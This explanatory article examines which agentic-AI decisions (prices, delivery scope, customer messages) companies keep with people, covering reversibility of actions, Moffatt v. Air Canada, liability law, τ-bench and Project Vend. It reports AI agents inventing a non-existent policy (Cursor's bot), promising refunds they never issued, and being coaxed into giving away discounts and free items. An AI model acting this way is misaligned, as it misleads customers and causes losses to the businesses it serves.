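# Which decisions in agentic systems should stay with humans: pricing, scope and customer communication

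## What an AI agent can redo and what it cannot

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as email, databases or payment systems. Companies use agents to answer customers, look up accounts, prepare quotes and write code, and some let the agent do most of that work alone. Many of these companies still have a person decide what customers pay, what they will get and what the company tells them. The usual reason is that a company can throw away a bad draft but cannot take back a price that a customer has read.

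### Why agents retry

Somebody gives the agent a goal, and its language model chooses a first step and makes a tool call, which is one use of a tool, such as reading a record or sending a message. The model then uses the result to choose the next step, and the cycle repeats. *How the agent loop works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the same cycle.

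In Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an employee asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and files the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether it should fetch the company's expense policy, then try again once it knows the cap. The failed submission does no harm, and the agent learns from it that there is a cap.

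Most self-correction by agents works this way. *Practical Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent acts, tests its results and adjusts until it meets the goal. Some set-ups deliberately produce more work than they need. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* suggests that an agent facing a software bug explore three fixes in parallel while a judge challenges each one. Presumably at least two of the three are discarded without causing a problem.

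Retrying makes an agent more likely to get a task right at least once. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time, the chance of at least one success in three independent tries is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, while the chance that all three succeed is 0.7³, or 34.3%. Schmid's *Pass@k vs Pass^k* explains these two measures, which are called pass@k and pass^k respectively, where *k* is the number of tries. A programmer who can run three versions and keep one that passes the tests has a 97.3% chance of getting a working version. If three customers each write in once, the chance that the same agent handles all three correctly is 34.3%.

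The higher number applies only if there is a way to tell the good result from the bad ones and the bad ones do almost no harm. Code often comes with tests, and an agent can check a price quote against a price list, provided it consults the right one. Even when both conditions hold, retries need a limit. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* advises companies to set one and to hand the case to a person once the agent exceeds it. This kind of handover is called an escalation, whether a rule or the agent's own uncertainty requires it.

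### Three classes of action

A *retryable output* is a result that the company can discard and produce again before anyone outside has seen or relied on it, such as a draft quote in the sales system. A *compensable action* is one that the company cannot undo but can offset at a cost. If the agent charges a customer's card twice, the company refunds one charge, pays the fee and deals with the complaint. An *irreversible action* is one that the company can neither undo nor fully offset. For example, an agent writes to a customer that a replacement system will be running in May, and the customer cancels its old supplier.

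The middle category comes from database engineering. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem described the saga, a long job split into steps, each with a compensating step to run if a later one fails. *POLAR* (2026) traces the idea into current agent research, where a system called SagaLLM writes the compensating actions as it builds the workflow and runs them in reverse order on failure. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and state in agents, counts only 27 works out of 435 with any rollback mechanism, and reports that mechanisms for undoing an outside effect such as a payment are rarer still.

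Researchers disagree about how reversible a sent email is. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classes it as compensable, because the sender can send a correction. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) puts any intended delivery of content to outsiders in the most severe of its five classes, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Which view fits depends on when the correction arrives. If the customer hasn't opened the first email, the mistake causes only a little embarrassment, but if the customer has already cancelled a supplier because of it, the correction does not bring the supplier back. The sender rarely knows which has happened, so it seems prudent to treat every message to a customer as irreversible.

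### What decides the class

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full. Whoever acted must be able to write that state back without another person's help. No outside party may have seen, received or acted on the change. A company can arrange the first two with backups and permissions, but it cannot control the third once a message has gone out.

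Hard tasks produce more errors, but the difficulty of a task doesn't determine what the company can do about an error afterwards. An agent might spend two hours and several hundred tool calls on a forty-page tender and get the central calculation wrong, but the company can still delete the file. Typing one wrong digit into an email and sending it takes a second, and the company usually can't take the email back.

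Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user now wants, the cost of compensation is unavoidable, and that once it has taken a conflicting irreversible action, nobody can fully satisfy the new request. They attribute both problems to the actions available, not to the planner's skill. The proof follows directly from their definitions, so it is not much of a discovery about the world, but it does show why a better model is not enough, since it would presumably misquote less often but still could not unsend a misquote. The remedies they list are changes to the tools and the workflow, such as postponing the irreversible step.

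Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority makes a similar distinction in its guidance for companies, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, and can easily reschedule them, with one that emails external parties. It adds that changes become hard to reverse when they trigger obligations, such as a contract or a sale.

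In practice, people can find it hard to say who has seen what. Sufi rated 148 agent tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, and compared the ratings with the draft labels in the paper's registry. Only 75 ratings matched, and 67 of the other 73 were more severe than the draft labels, partly because of different assumptions about outside observers. Sufi was the only reviewer and also a co-author, so the comparison can't show which labels were right. But it suggests that even people who wrote the definitions can find it hard to judge whether an action can be undone.

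Treating an agent's actions as reversible until they leave the company is a simplification. Pan's *When the Agent Asks Forgiveness Instead of Permission* describes an agent that overwrites a customer's preferred contact channel in the sales database. By the time anyone spots the error, the system that assigns sales territories has already used the new value, so the company has to correct the effects even though no customer has seen anything. Decisions about price, scope and customer messages, however, become hard to reverse mainly when they reach the customer.

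### One email, three decisions

In an invented example used from here on, a customer emails a software firm to ask for a data-export feature. The firm's agent reads the request, opens the customer's account, searches earlier quotes and drafts a reply that offers the feature for $12,000 and promises delivery in two weeks. The right price is $18,000, and no engineer has agreed to two weeks.

That one email contains three decisions: price, scope and wording. The price is $12,000. The scope, meaning what the firm agrees to deliver, by when and on what conditions, is a data-export feature in two weeks, apparently with no conditions. The wording, "we will deliver", makes this an offer, whereas "we would estimate" would have opened a conversation. Wording can turn the price and scope into a commitment, a statement or act that a customer may hold the company to. The agent can also get one decision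 right and another wrong. For example, it could look up the price correctly and still promise a date that the firm cannot meet.

While the draft sits in the firm's system, all three errors are retryable. A second look at the price list and a few seconds of computing would fix the first of them. **The draft stops being retryable when the email leaves the firm for the customer's mailbox.** (If the mail system holds outgoing messages for a minute, the moment comes a minute later.)

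A fast correction may still work after that. But suppose the customer has obtained a budget of $12,000 and told its clients to expect exports by the end of the month. The firm can honour the price and give up $6,000, or refuse and face a dispute. Neither choice undoes what the customer told its clients. Blaming the software is unlikely to help, as Air Canada learned when a tribunal made it pay for its chatbot's misstatement of a refund rule.

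The mistake probably happened several steps before sending, when the agent searched earlier quotes and picked up an old price, but it only became expensive once the agent sent it. A pause just before sending can therefore catch errors from every earlier step, provided that the person reviewing the draft has a way to see them.

### How many actions are irreversible

The largest published count comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The company sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products, and had Claude classify each one. It found that 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be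 irreversible, and Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

These figures are reassuring but have serious limits. They cover only one provider's traffic. Claude assigned the labels, and when Anthropic's staff checked them by hand, they found that it sometimes marked human involvement where there was none, so the company treats its estimates of oversight as upper bounds. The estimates can also miss oversight, because a customer's staff may review an agent's output where Anthropic cannot observe it. Claude also could not reliably distinguish real actions from tests.

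Two other limits of Anthropic's data matter more for quotes and customer messages. First, software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, while customer service, sales and finance contribute at most a few percentage points each. Coding agents edit files repeatedly, which adds many retryable steps to the total. Second, Anthropic looked at each call separately from the job it belonged to, so the share of irreversible calls is a poor guide to the share of jobs that include one. If an agent makes 24 lookups and edits to prepare a quote and then sends it, only 4% of its calls are irreversible, even though every job ends with one.

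The three percentages also can't be combined. Although 73% of all calls had some human involvement, the share among irreversible calls may be different.

If 0.8% is exactly right, eight of every 1,000 calls are irreversible. For simplicity, this example assumes that the other 992 can be retried and that the agent errs equally often in both groups. The eight then account for half of the total loss if one irreversible mistake costs 124 times as much as one retry, because 992 divided by 8 is 124. If a retry costs ten cents, that threshold is $12.40. The misquote in the invented case costs $6,000, so the two groups would cause equal losses only if the agent erred nearly 500 times less often on irreversible calls than on retryable ones. The dollar figures are made up and Anthropic did not measure losses, but the conclusion holds even if the figures change a lot. Companies that weigh the chance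 of an error against its cost, as several formal methods do, will find that a few actions account for much of their expected loss.

### The position under examination

Those few actions are the obvious candidates for a human decision. OpenAI's guide recommends human oversight of sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments, until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. IMDA also recommends human approval at checkpoints such as sending communications and making payments.

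The position examined here covers fewer actions but sets a stricter condition. People keep control of price, scope and customer communication until the company can defend the evidence trail to a customer. A company can become confident privately, by watching a dashboard for a month, but a customer who has received a wrong quote is harder to convince.

Anthropic's data support an argument against heavy supervision. New users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and warns that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. That seems right for code,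 but Anthropic concedes that software suits this style of oversight unusually well because people can test and review the output before they release it. Watching and stepping in works while the output can still be redone, which is no longer possible once an email has arrived. Keeping decisions about pricing, scope and customer communication with humans does not require approval of every action either. In the invented case, the agent could do all of its searching and drafting alone.

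"Evidence trail" covers both the *case record* and the *track record*. The case record stores the inputs to one decision, the rule the agent applied, what it proposed, who approved the proposal and what the company sent. The track record is the agent's measured error rate over many comparable decisions.

A customer who asks why its quote was $18,000 when another firm paid $12,000 needs the case record, because a 98% accuracy rate doesn't explain an individual quote. The track record is what a sales director needs when deciding whether the agent may send quotes unreviewed, since one well-documented quote could be luck. Even a 98% rate deserves scrutiny, because if errors are independent, the agent has only about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of getting 100 quotes in a row right.

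## Customer communication: why a company is held to what its agent says

A wrong answer from an agent rarely turns into a legal liability. For that to happen, the customer has to believe the answer, act on it and lose money as a result. The company then has to refuse to cover the loss, the customer has to care enough to bring a claim, and a court or tribunal has to hold the company responsible. Most wrong answers don't get that far because the customer double-checks, the company pays or the sum is too small to fight over, although the best-known dispute that did was over C$880.

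### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, reproduces the chatbot's answer from Moffatt's screenshot. According to the chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another Air Canada page, where the airline ruled out claims made after the trip.

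Moffatt bought the outward ticket on 11 November for C$794.98 and the return on 16 November for C$845.38. Moffatt also phoned the airline on the 11th, and a representative put the bereavement fare at about C$380 each way. The tribunal had no evidence that the representative mentioned whether a customer could apply afterwards, so Moffatt still had the wrong rule after speaking to an employee.

Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline into February. After Moffatt sent the screenshot, a representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and wrote that Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not pay the refund.

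Moffatt named no legal ground for the claim. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation. For such a claim to succeed, the company must owe the customer a duty of care and must have carelessly made an untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement. The customer must have reasonably relied on that statement and lost something as a result. Rivers found that the ordinary relationship between a business and a consumer created the duty. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and he saw no reason why customers should check one part of its website against another. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have paid full fare to fly at the last minute.

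Air Canada mainly argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot, but it did not explain why. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect describing the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", which he called "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is his paraphrase, although retellings such as The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* attribute it to the airline. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

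The award came to C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages fell short of the claim mainly because Rivers added taxes and airport charges to the C$380 fares. (The fare components in the decision actually give C$670.88. Two of the totals are ten dollars out, both at Moffatt's expense.)

After the chatbot answered, the only decision Air Canada still controlled was whether to refuse Moffatt's claim. It could have paid him in February 2023 roughly what it eventually lost, with much less publicity. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, wondered in National Magazine whether the airline should have settled, though he added that outsiders don't know whether it tried.

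### What the ruling leaves open

A small-claims ruling binds only the two parties. Rivers decided this case on written submissions, and Air Canada filed very little. A better-prepared company would have several points to argue.

The first question is how much care is enough. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked or how anyone had tested it, so Rivers did not have to decide how much testing would be reasonable. The answer would matter to a company with a good track record. The chatbot may not have used a large language model, since Moffatt consulted it a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT.

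Air Canada also cited its tariff, the document that sets out its terms, but did not file the relevant part. Rivers held that it had therefore proved no contractual defence, so we don't know how he would have ruled if he had seen the wording. A tribunal might also judge reliance differently when the customer is a business. Moffatt was a bereaved traveller booking a seat for the next day, whereas a purchasing department has more time to query a surprisingly low quote.

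As far as the 2026 legal commentary shows, no later ruling has filled these gaps. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) cites only Moffatt, although its headline refers to "courts". Dickinson Wright, a US law firm, expects American courts to reach the same result in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), but the American cases it cites don't settle whether a company must honour what its agent told a customer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a court let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward, and in *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant was able to pursue the supplier of an AI hiring tool. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, find no reported South African case on the point, though they think the reasoning in Moffatt could plausibly appeal to South African judges.

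There is therefore little legal authority specific to AI agents. The expectation that companies will have to answer for what their agents say rests mostly on older law about statements and promises, which already applied to employees, brochures and websites.

### Whether the agent could make the promise

A misrepresentation claim compensates a customer for relying on a false statement. A customer may prefer to argue that the company made a contract and must perform it. In the invented case, the software firm's agent writes that "we will deliver" a data-export feature in two weeks for $12,000. If the customer replies "yes, please go ahead", the exchange looks like an offer and an acceptance. The firm will want to respond that the agent had no authority to make the offer.

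With human staff, this response often fails because of a rule called apparent authority. Suppose a shop forbids its sales staff to give discounts but puts one of them behind a desk marked "Trade accounts". A customer who negotiates a discount there can't know about the ban. If the shop's own conduct made it reasonable to think the salesperson could agree the discount, the shop has to honour it. The shop can take up the breach with the salesperson later.

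In law, an "agent" is a person who acts for somebody else, so an AI system does not qualify. Dickinson Wright points out that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. This gives companies little protection, because a firm can hardly argue that its own instrument exceeded its authority. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, also allows contracts formed by "electronic agents" to bind a company even if no human reviewed the deal.

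A company may win the argument about its chatbot's authority and still lose the case. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* separates whether a chatbot changed the terms from whether it misled the customer. It also lists waiver and estoppel. A company waives a right by showing that it won't insist on it, and estoppel can stop a company from going back on its word after a customer has relied on it. Much depends on the setting the company chose. A customer has much more reason to rely on a chatbot that sits behind a login, greets them by name and discusses their account than on one that gives office hours on a public page.

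Limits on what an agent may do therefore offer little protection if they exist only in the company's settings. They may stop the agent from sending a bad promise, but once the promise is sent, a customer who never saw the limits can't be expected to have read the message with them in mind.

### Obvious mistakes

Sometimes a customer cannot hold a company to a price that was plainly wrong. The doctrine of unilateral mistake covers cases where one side is mistaken about the deal and the other side knows it when agreeing. The buyer who loses is typically one who spotted the error and hurried to accept before the seller noticed.

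The $12,000 quote probably falls outside the doctrine. The customer may not know that the usual price is $18,000, and if it does, it could easily take the one-third discount for a promotion. The firm would therefore struggle to show that the customer knew of any mistake. If the agent had dropped three zeros and quoted $18, the firm would have a strong case for refusing to honor the price. No fixed percentage separates the two cases, so a court would look at the product, the going rate and anything the customer wrote at the time, such as an internal email urging colleagues to accept quickly.

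Holding a company to what its agent says gets harder when the buyer is also using software. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (IMDA, 2026), a discussion paper based on meetings of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, discusses the leading case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and failed to update some security credentials, which cut its system off from outside market data. A trading program belonging to B2C2 then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine argued that the trades should not stand because they were obviously a mistake.

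The majority of the court disagreed. No human at B2C2 had watched the trades as they happened, so the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known when writing the program. They found that the programmer had known of no mistake, and they let the trades stand. The minority would have asked whether every reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognised the price as a gross error.

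Both programs in that case were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. IMDA's group thought it an open question whether the majority's test would apply to AI agents, which may do things no programmer contemplated. If it does, a company whose agent misquotes a price to another company's agent may have trouble escaping even an absurd one, because nobody on the buying side knew of the mistake. The minority's test would help the seller, but IMDA notes that it would also make contracts less certain, since the outcome would depend on what judges consider commercially reasonable.

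In negligence, the type of harm generally has to be foreseeable, but the exact way it came about does not. This weakens a company's excuse that nobody could have foreseen its agent's particular answer. A company that lets an agent discuss refunds can foresee that a wrong answer may cost a customer money, even if it could not have guessed the wording. Some members of IMDA's group went further and suggested that, because people already know agents behave unpredictably, companies that use them may have accepted that risk.

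Contract terms can make a company less tightly bound by what its agent does or says. IMDA gives the example of a company that lets agents buy goods, has people review the purchases weekly, and includes a right to cancel within the week in its contracts. The software firm could likewise state on every quote that it takes effect only once a named employee confirms it. That would let the firm withdraw some promises it otherwise couldn't, provided the customer notices the condition and the firm doesn't routinely ignore it.

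### Consumer law and unclear prices

Consumer statutes can be stricter than negligence law. The Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct in business, and a company can breach it without being careless. A company sued in negligence can try to defend itself by showing that it tested its agent thoroughly. Under a rule like the Australian one, the same evidence may help reduce a penalty, but it doesn't make a misleading statement lawful.

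Inside Retail reports that the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission warned in 2025 that misleading AI-generated responses could expose companies to enforcement and significant penalties. Refunds are a particular risk because Australian shoppers have statutory remedies for faulty goods. A chatbot that tells a shopper they have no remedy can mislead them even if it quotes the store's policy word for word.

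Inside Retail also describes two retailers that had trouble with their AI assistants. Woolworths, a supermarket chain, upgraded its shopping assistant Olive with Google's Gemini platform. Customers shared screenshots of it rambling about its "mother", which became a joke. More seriously, later testing found that it gave unclear or incorrect answers about basic product prices and drifted into stock checks and pickup fees. Woolworths quickly adjusted it. Bunnings, a hardware chain, tightened its assistant after it gave step-by-step instructions for replacing the plug on an extension cord, which is illegal for unlicensed customers to do in Queensland. Inside Retail mentions no penalty in either case, so the cases show that companies are exposed but not how a regulator would respond.

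An agent that answers a price question with "it depends on your store" has not made an offer the shopper can accept, so the shopper has no contract claim. But a shopper who gets three vague answers and then pays more than expected at the till may well feel misled. A supermarket agent can also repeat a small error to thousands of people before anyone complains, so total exposure depends less on the size of each error than on how long the company takes to notice.

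Authorities elsewhere have mostly pointed to existing law instead of writing new rules on liability. The Business Times reported in January 2026 that Singapore's minister Josephine Teo thought it "too early" to say how to assign liability for an agent's error, but insisted that consumer protection law still applied. FINRA, which oversees American broker-dealers, warned firms in its 2026 oversight report to develop procedures for agents that act beyond what the user intended, according to PYMNTS.

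### Who bears the loss

A company that has paid a customer for its agent's mistake probably can't recover the money from the AI supplier under its contract. Dickinson Wright describe the updated commercial terms of one of the largest AI providers, which make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. If the software firm has signed similar terms and honours its agent's misquote, it bears the $6,000 itself.

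The end customer usually can't sue the supplier for breach of contract either, because ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The company therefore answers to its customer under general law and can't pass the loss back to the supplier. IMDA's group worried that consumers could be left in a similar position. If every party with more bargaining power disclaims responsibility, consumers bear most of the risk, although they know least about the system.

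Statutes limit how far a contract can exclude liability for AI output. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) explains that in England the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 controls exclusion clauses in many business settings, and that a blanket exclusion of all loss from AI output may protect a supplier less than it expects, especially if it conflicts with the supplier's core obligations. Singapore has comparable legislation. These limits also apply to the company's own disclaimers. A line under the chat window saying that the assistant can make mistakes might make it less reasonable for a customer to rely on an odd answer, but it is hard to reconcile with telling customers to use the assistant for exactly that question.

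A company can also use insurance to move the risk. In May 2025 Lloyd's of London launched policies, offered through the start-up Armilla, that cover court claims against a business when an AI product underperforms and harms a customer. Such a policy doesn't cover the many losses from a wrong message that never become claims.

In April 2025, for example, Sam, the front-line support bot at the coding tool company Cursor, told a developer that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. No such policy existed. Co-founder Michael Truell corrected the statement on Reddit and said that customers could use Cursor on several machines, but PYMNTS reports that the invented rule had already circulated on Reddit and Hacker News by then.

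The fake rule hurt Cursor without a tribunal having to decide who was responsible. The bot had promised nobody anything, and a customer who cancelled because of the rule would have had trouble proving much of a loss, but developers who read about it had reason to look at competitors. The bot needed only permission to reply to cause this, not access to prices or accounts, so a company that restricts only its agent's access to the payment system is not protected against this kind of mistake.

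### How well agents follow a company's rules

The usual test of this ability is τ-bench (tau-bench), which the AI company Sierra introduced in 2024. Each task gives an agent a written company policy, a database of customers and orders, and tools for reading and changing the records. A second language model plays the customer and has private instructions, such as to return a pair of shoes and, if that fails, ask for an exchange. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, look up the order and do only what the policy allows, which sometimes means refusing. A program then checks that the database matches the result of correct handling and that the agent gave the customer any required information. The first version covered a shop and an airline. A 2025 successor, τ²-bench, added telecom support, in which the simulated customer also has to take actions such as changing a phone setting.

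Scoring by database makes the test objective and inexpensive to run, but it misses much of what matters in customer communication. In the original design, an agent could tell a customer something false about a refund rule and still pass if it left the records in the right state and mentioned the required facts. Air Canada's chatbot changed no records, so a database check would not have caught its error. An agent can also promise something and then not do it, as agents in simulated businesses have done with refunds.

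τ-bench popularised pass^k, the chance that all *k* tries succeed. To estimate it, the testers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. For that task, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the successes divided by the number of ways to choose *k* runs from all of them, or C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). They then average over all tasks. With ten runs, nine successes and *k* = 8, the estimate is 9/45, or 20%, even though the agent succeeded nine times out of ten.

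An agent that handles 95% of cases correctly has about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of getting eight independent cases all right. The same 95% average can come from different patterns of failure, which pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight tries at the same task, helps distinguish. If every task has a 95% chance of success on each try, pass^8 is 66%. If the agent always succeeds on 95% of tasks and always fails on the other 5%, pass^8 averages 95% across tasks. Eight customers with randomly chosen questions have the same 66% chance of all being treated correctly under either pattern. But a company can find consistent failures by testing each question once and then route those questions to a person, whereas random failures can occur on any question. Consistent failures are also worse for the customers they affect, since a chatbot that is always wrong about bereavement fares gives the wrong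 answer to every bereaved customer who asks about them.

In 2024, GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed fewer than half of the original tasks, and its pass^8 in the shop setting was below 25%. By August 2025, OpenAI was reporting 96.7% on the telephone-support tasks in τ²-bench for GPT-5, a model it has since replaced, with lower scores in the other two settings. At 96.7% per case, the chance of eight correct cases in a row is about 76%. That is a large improvement in a year, and the 2024 figures are out of date as evidence that agents can't follow a policy. Real customers are messier than simulated ones, though, and real policies contradict each other more often, as Air Canada's two answers did.

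### The case for letting agents answer

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, gave its agent an unusually large share of customer service. In February 2024 it said that its assistant, built with OpenAI, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. The work included refunds, returns, cancellations and disputes. Klarna reported that the typical time to resolve a customer's problem had fallen from eleven minutes to under two, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers were about as satisfied with the assistant as with its human staff. It compared the assistant's workload to that of 700 full-time employees.

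In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given cost too much weight and had ended up with lower quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the assistant, which went on answering most of the routine questions, although people often cite the change as a reversal of the company's automation.

All of these figures come from Klarna, which had commercial reasons to publish flattering ones. Satisfaction ratings are also a poor measure of accuracy. Moffatt would presumably have given Air Canada's chatbot a good rating on 11 November 2022 and a much lower one the following February. The fall in repeat enquiries is better evidence of accuracy, since people who get a wrong answer often come back, though some give up.

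The economic argument holds without the Klarna example. Suppose an agent saves a retailer $4 per conversation, and one conversation in 5,000 ends in a wrong promise that costs $600 to honour. The promises then cost 12 cents per conversation, so the retailer would lose money by having a person read every message. Now suppose the software firm's agent misquotes by $6,000 in one email out of 50. The expected loss is $120 per email, which is more than a few minutes of an employee's time would cost. These numbers are invented, but they show why companies can reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same agent. An agent can safely answer many questions alone if a mistake is cheap and the company is willing to honour whatever the agent says.

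That last condition is easy to forget. If the retailer saves $4 on each conversation but fights every customer who holds it to a wrong answer, it keeps the savings and makes its customers pay for the agent's mistakes, which is more or less what Air Canada tried to do.

### Telling customers about AI and letting them reach a person

In the European Union, the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026, and national authorities can enforce them. Providers of a system that talks to people must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Article 50 does not give customers a right to speak to a person. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that the duties apply whether or not a system counts as high-risk, so an ordinary customer service agent is covered. The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the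 Act but left Article 50 largely untouched, according to Ropes & Gray.

California already prohibits anyone from using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. A broader law, AB 1609, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue from presenting a customer service chatbot as human, and requires them to clearly disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026).

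Companies covered by the law must also let customers ask for a person during business hours, and make a good faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to offer an appointment within one business day. Public prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. Customers cannot sue under the law, but they keep any other legal claims they have.

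An earlier version allowed only five minutes. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), testimony from March, called its time limits too rigid. Legislators later lengthened the limit and added the appointment option and the good faith standard, as the drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) show. These changes partly answer the objection, but a company that had hoped to close its call centre still has to keep people available.

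According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the handover to a person into their AI customer service products, and Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. Under that pricing, a company has one less reason to keep customers away from its staff.

The invented software firm would probably fall outside AB 1609 even with enough revenue, because the law defines a customer as a natural person living in California and exempts business-to-business channels. Where the law applies, it requires a person to be available but sets no standard for what that person must know or be authorized to decide. Reaching a person by phone on the first day did not prevent Moffatt's dispute.

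## Pricing: what happens when agents set prices and grant discounts

Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's existing refund rule. An agent that sets prices can lose its company money without telling a customer anything false. If it offers a feature for $12,000, the company has offered that price, even if nobody there would have approved it. The risk depends heavily on how much of the price the agent controls.

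### Three ways to arrive at a price

An agent has the least freedom when it applies a fixed rule. It works out what the customer wants and what kind of customer they are, and a price list or formula sets the price. The software firm might charge every business $18,000 for a data-export feature and give charities 5% off. The agent could mistake a company for a charity and give it the 5% discount, but it couldn't decide to give 20% off.

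A company can also let the agent choose a price within a set range. The company might accept anything from $16,200 to $18,000, and the agent could offer the lower end to a large customer or to one that seems about to leave.

When an agent negotiates with a customer, anything the customer writes may change the price. The agent may also offer better payment terms or extra features to close the deal. Sometimes the only limit is a general instruction to make a profit.

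A company can be wrong about which of these things its agent is doing. In the invented case, the firm probably believed that its agent was applying a rule, but the agent copied an earlier quote. The $12,000 may have been what one salesperson agreed with one difficult customer years ago. If so, the agent turned the result of a negotiation into a rule without anyone deciding that it should.

### What a discount does to the margin

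Suppose the feature costs the firm $12,600 to build and support. At $18,000, the firm makes $5,400, a margin of 30%. The agent cut the price by a third, to $12,000, so the firm loses $600.

Smaller discounts also cost more than they appear to. If the margin is a share *m* of the full price and the discount is a share *d*, the firm needs *m* / (*m* − *d*) times as many sales to earn the same profit. A 10% discount on this feature removes a third of the profit on each sale, so the firm has to sell 50% more to make up for it.

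| Price | Discount | Profit per sale | Sales needed to earn $5,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18,000 | none | $5,400 | 1 |
| $16,200 | 10% | $3,600 | 1.5 |
| $15,300 | 15% | $2,700 | 2 |
| $12,600 | 30% | $0 | no number is enough |
| $12,000 | 33.3% | −$600 | no number is enough |

The table uses a cost of $12,600 for every sale. If the firm has already built the feature for another customer, the next sale may cost it very little, and $12,000 could be a good price. An agent that can look up old quotes but not costs cannot tell which case applies.

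### What happens after a wrong price

The loss on the first sale may be the smallest part of the damage. A customer that has paid $12,000 will probably treat that as the normal price. When it wants the same feature for a second division, the firm has to ask for 50% more to get back to $18,000, and the agent's earlier mistake is a weak justification for the increase.

Other customers may also find out about the discount. If five of them paid $18,000 and each asks for $6,000 back, the firm faces claims of $30,000 over a sale that lost it $600. It may not have to pay them, but some business contracts promise a customer that nobody else will pay less. Even without such a promise, the firm has to explain the difference. A difference based on volume or contract length is easier to defend than one that arose because another customer argued more with the agent.

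### Project Vend: discounts for anyone who asked

Anthropic had most of these problems when it let an agent run a small shop in its office for about a month. *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop, which was mainly a fridge and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, and instructed the agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 called Claudius, to make a profit. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack.

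Claudius lost money. When tungsten cubes became popular with employees, it quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, so it sold potentially high-margin goods at a loss. It also missed chances to charge more. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online in the United States, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

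Employees also talked Claudius into giving out numerous discount codes. Many other people then used those discounts to lower prices they had already been quoted. Some people got items for free, including a tungsten cube.

One employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced it would eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. An agent can evidently accept a criticism of its pricing, and even explain it well, and still price the same way a week later.

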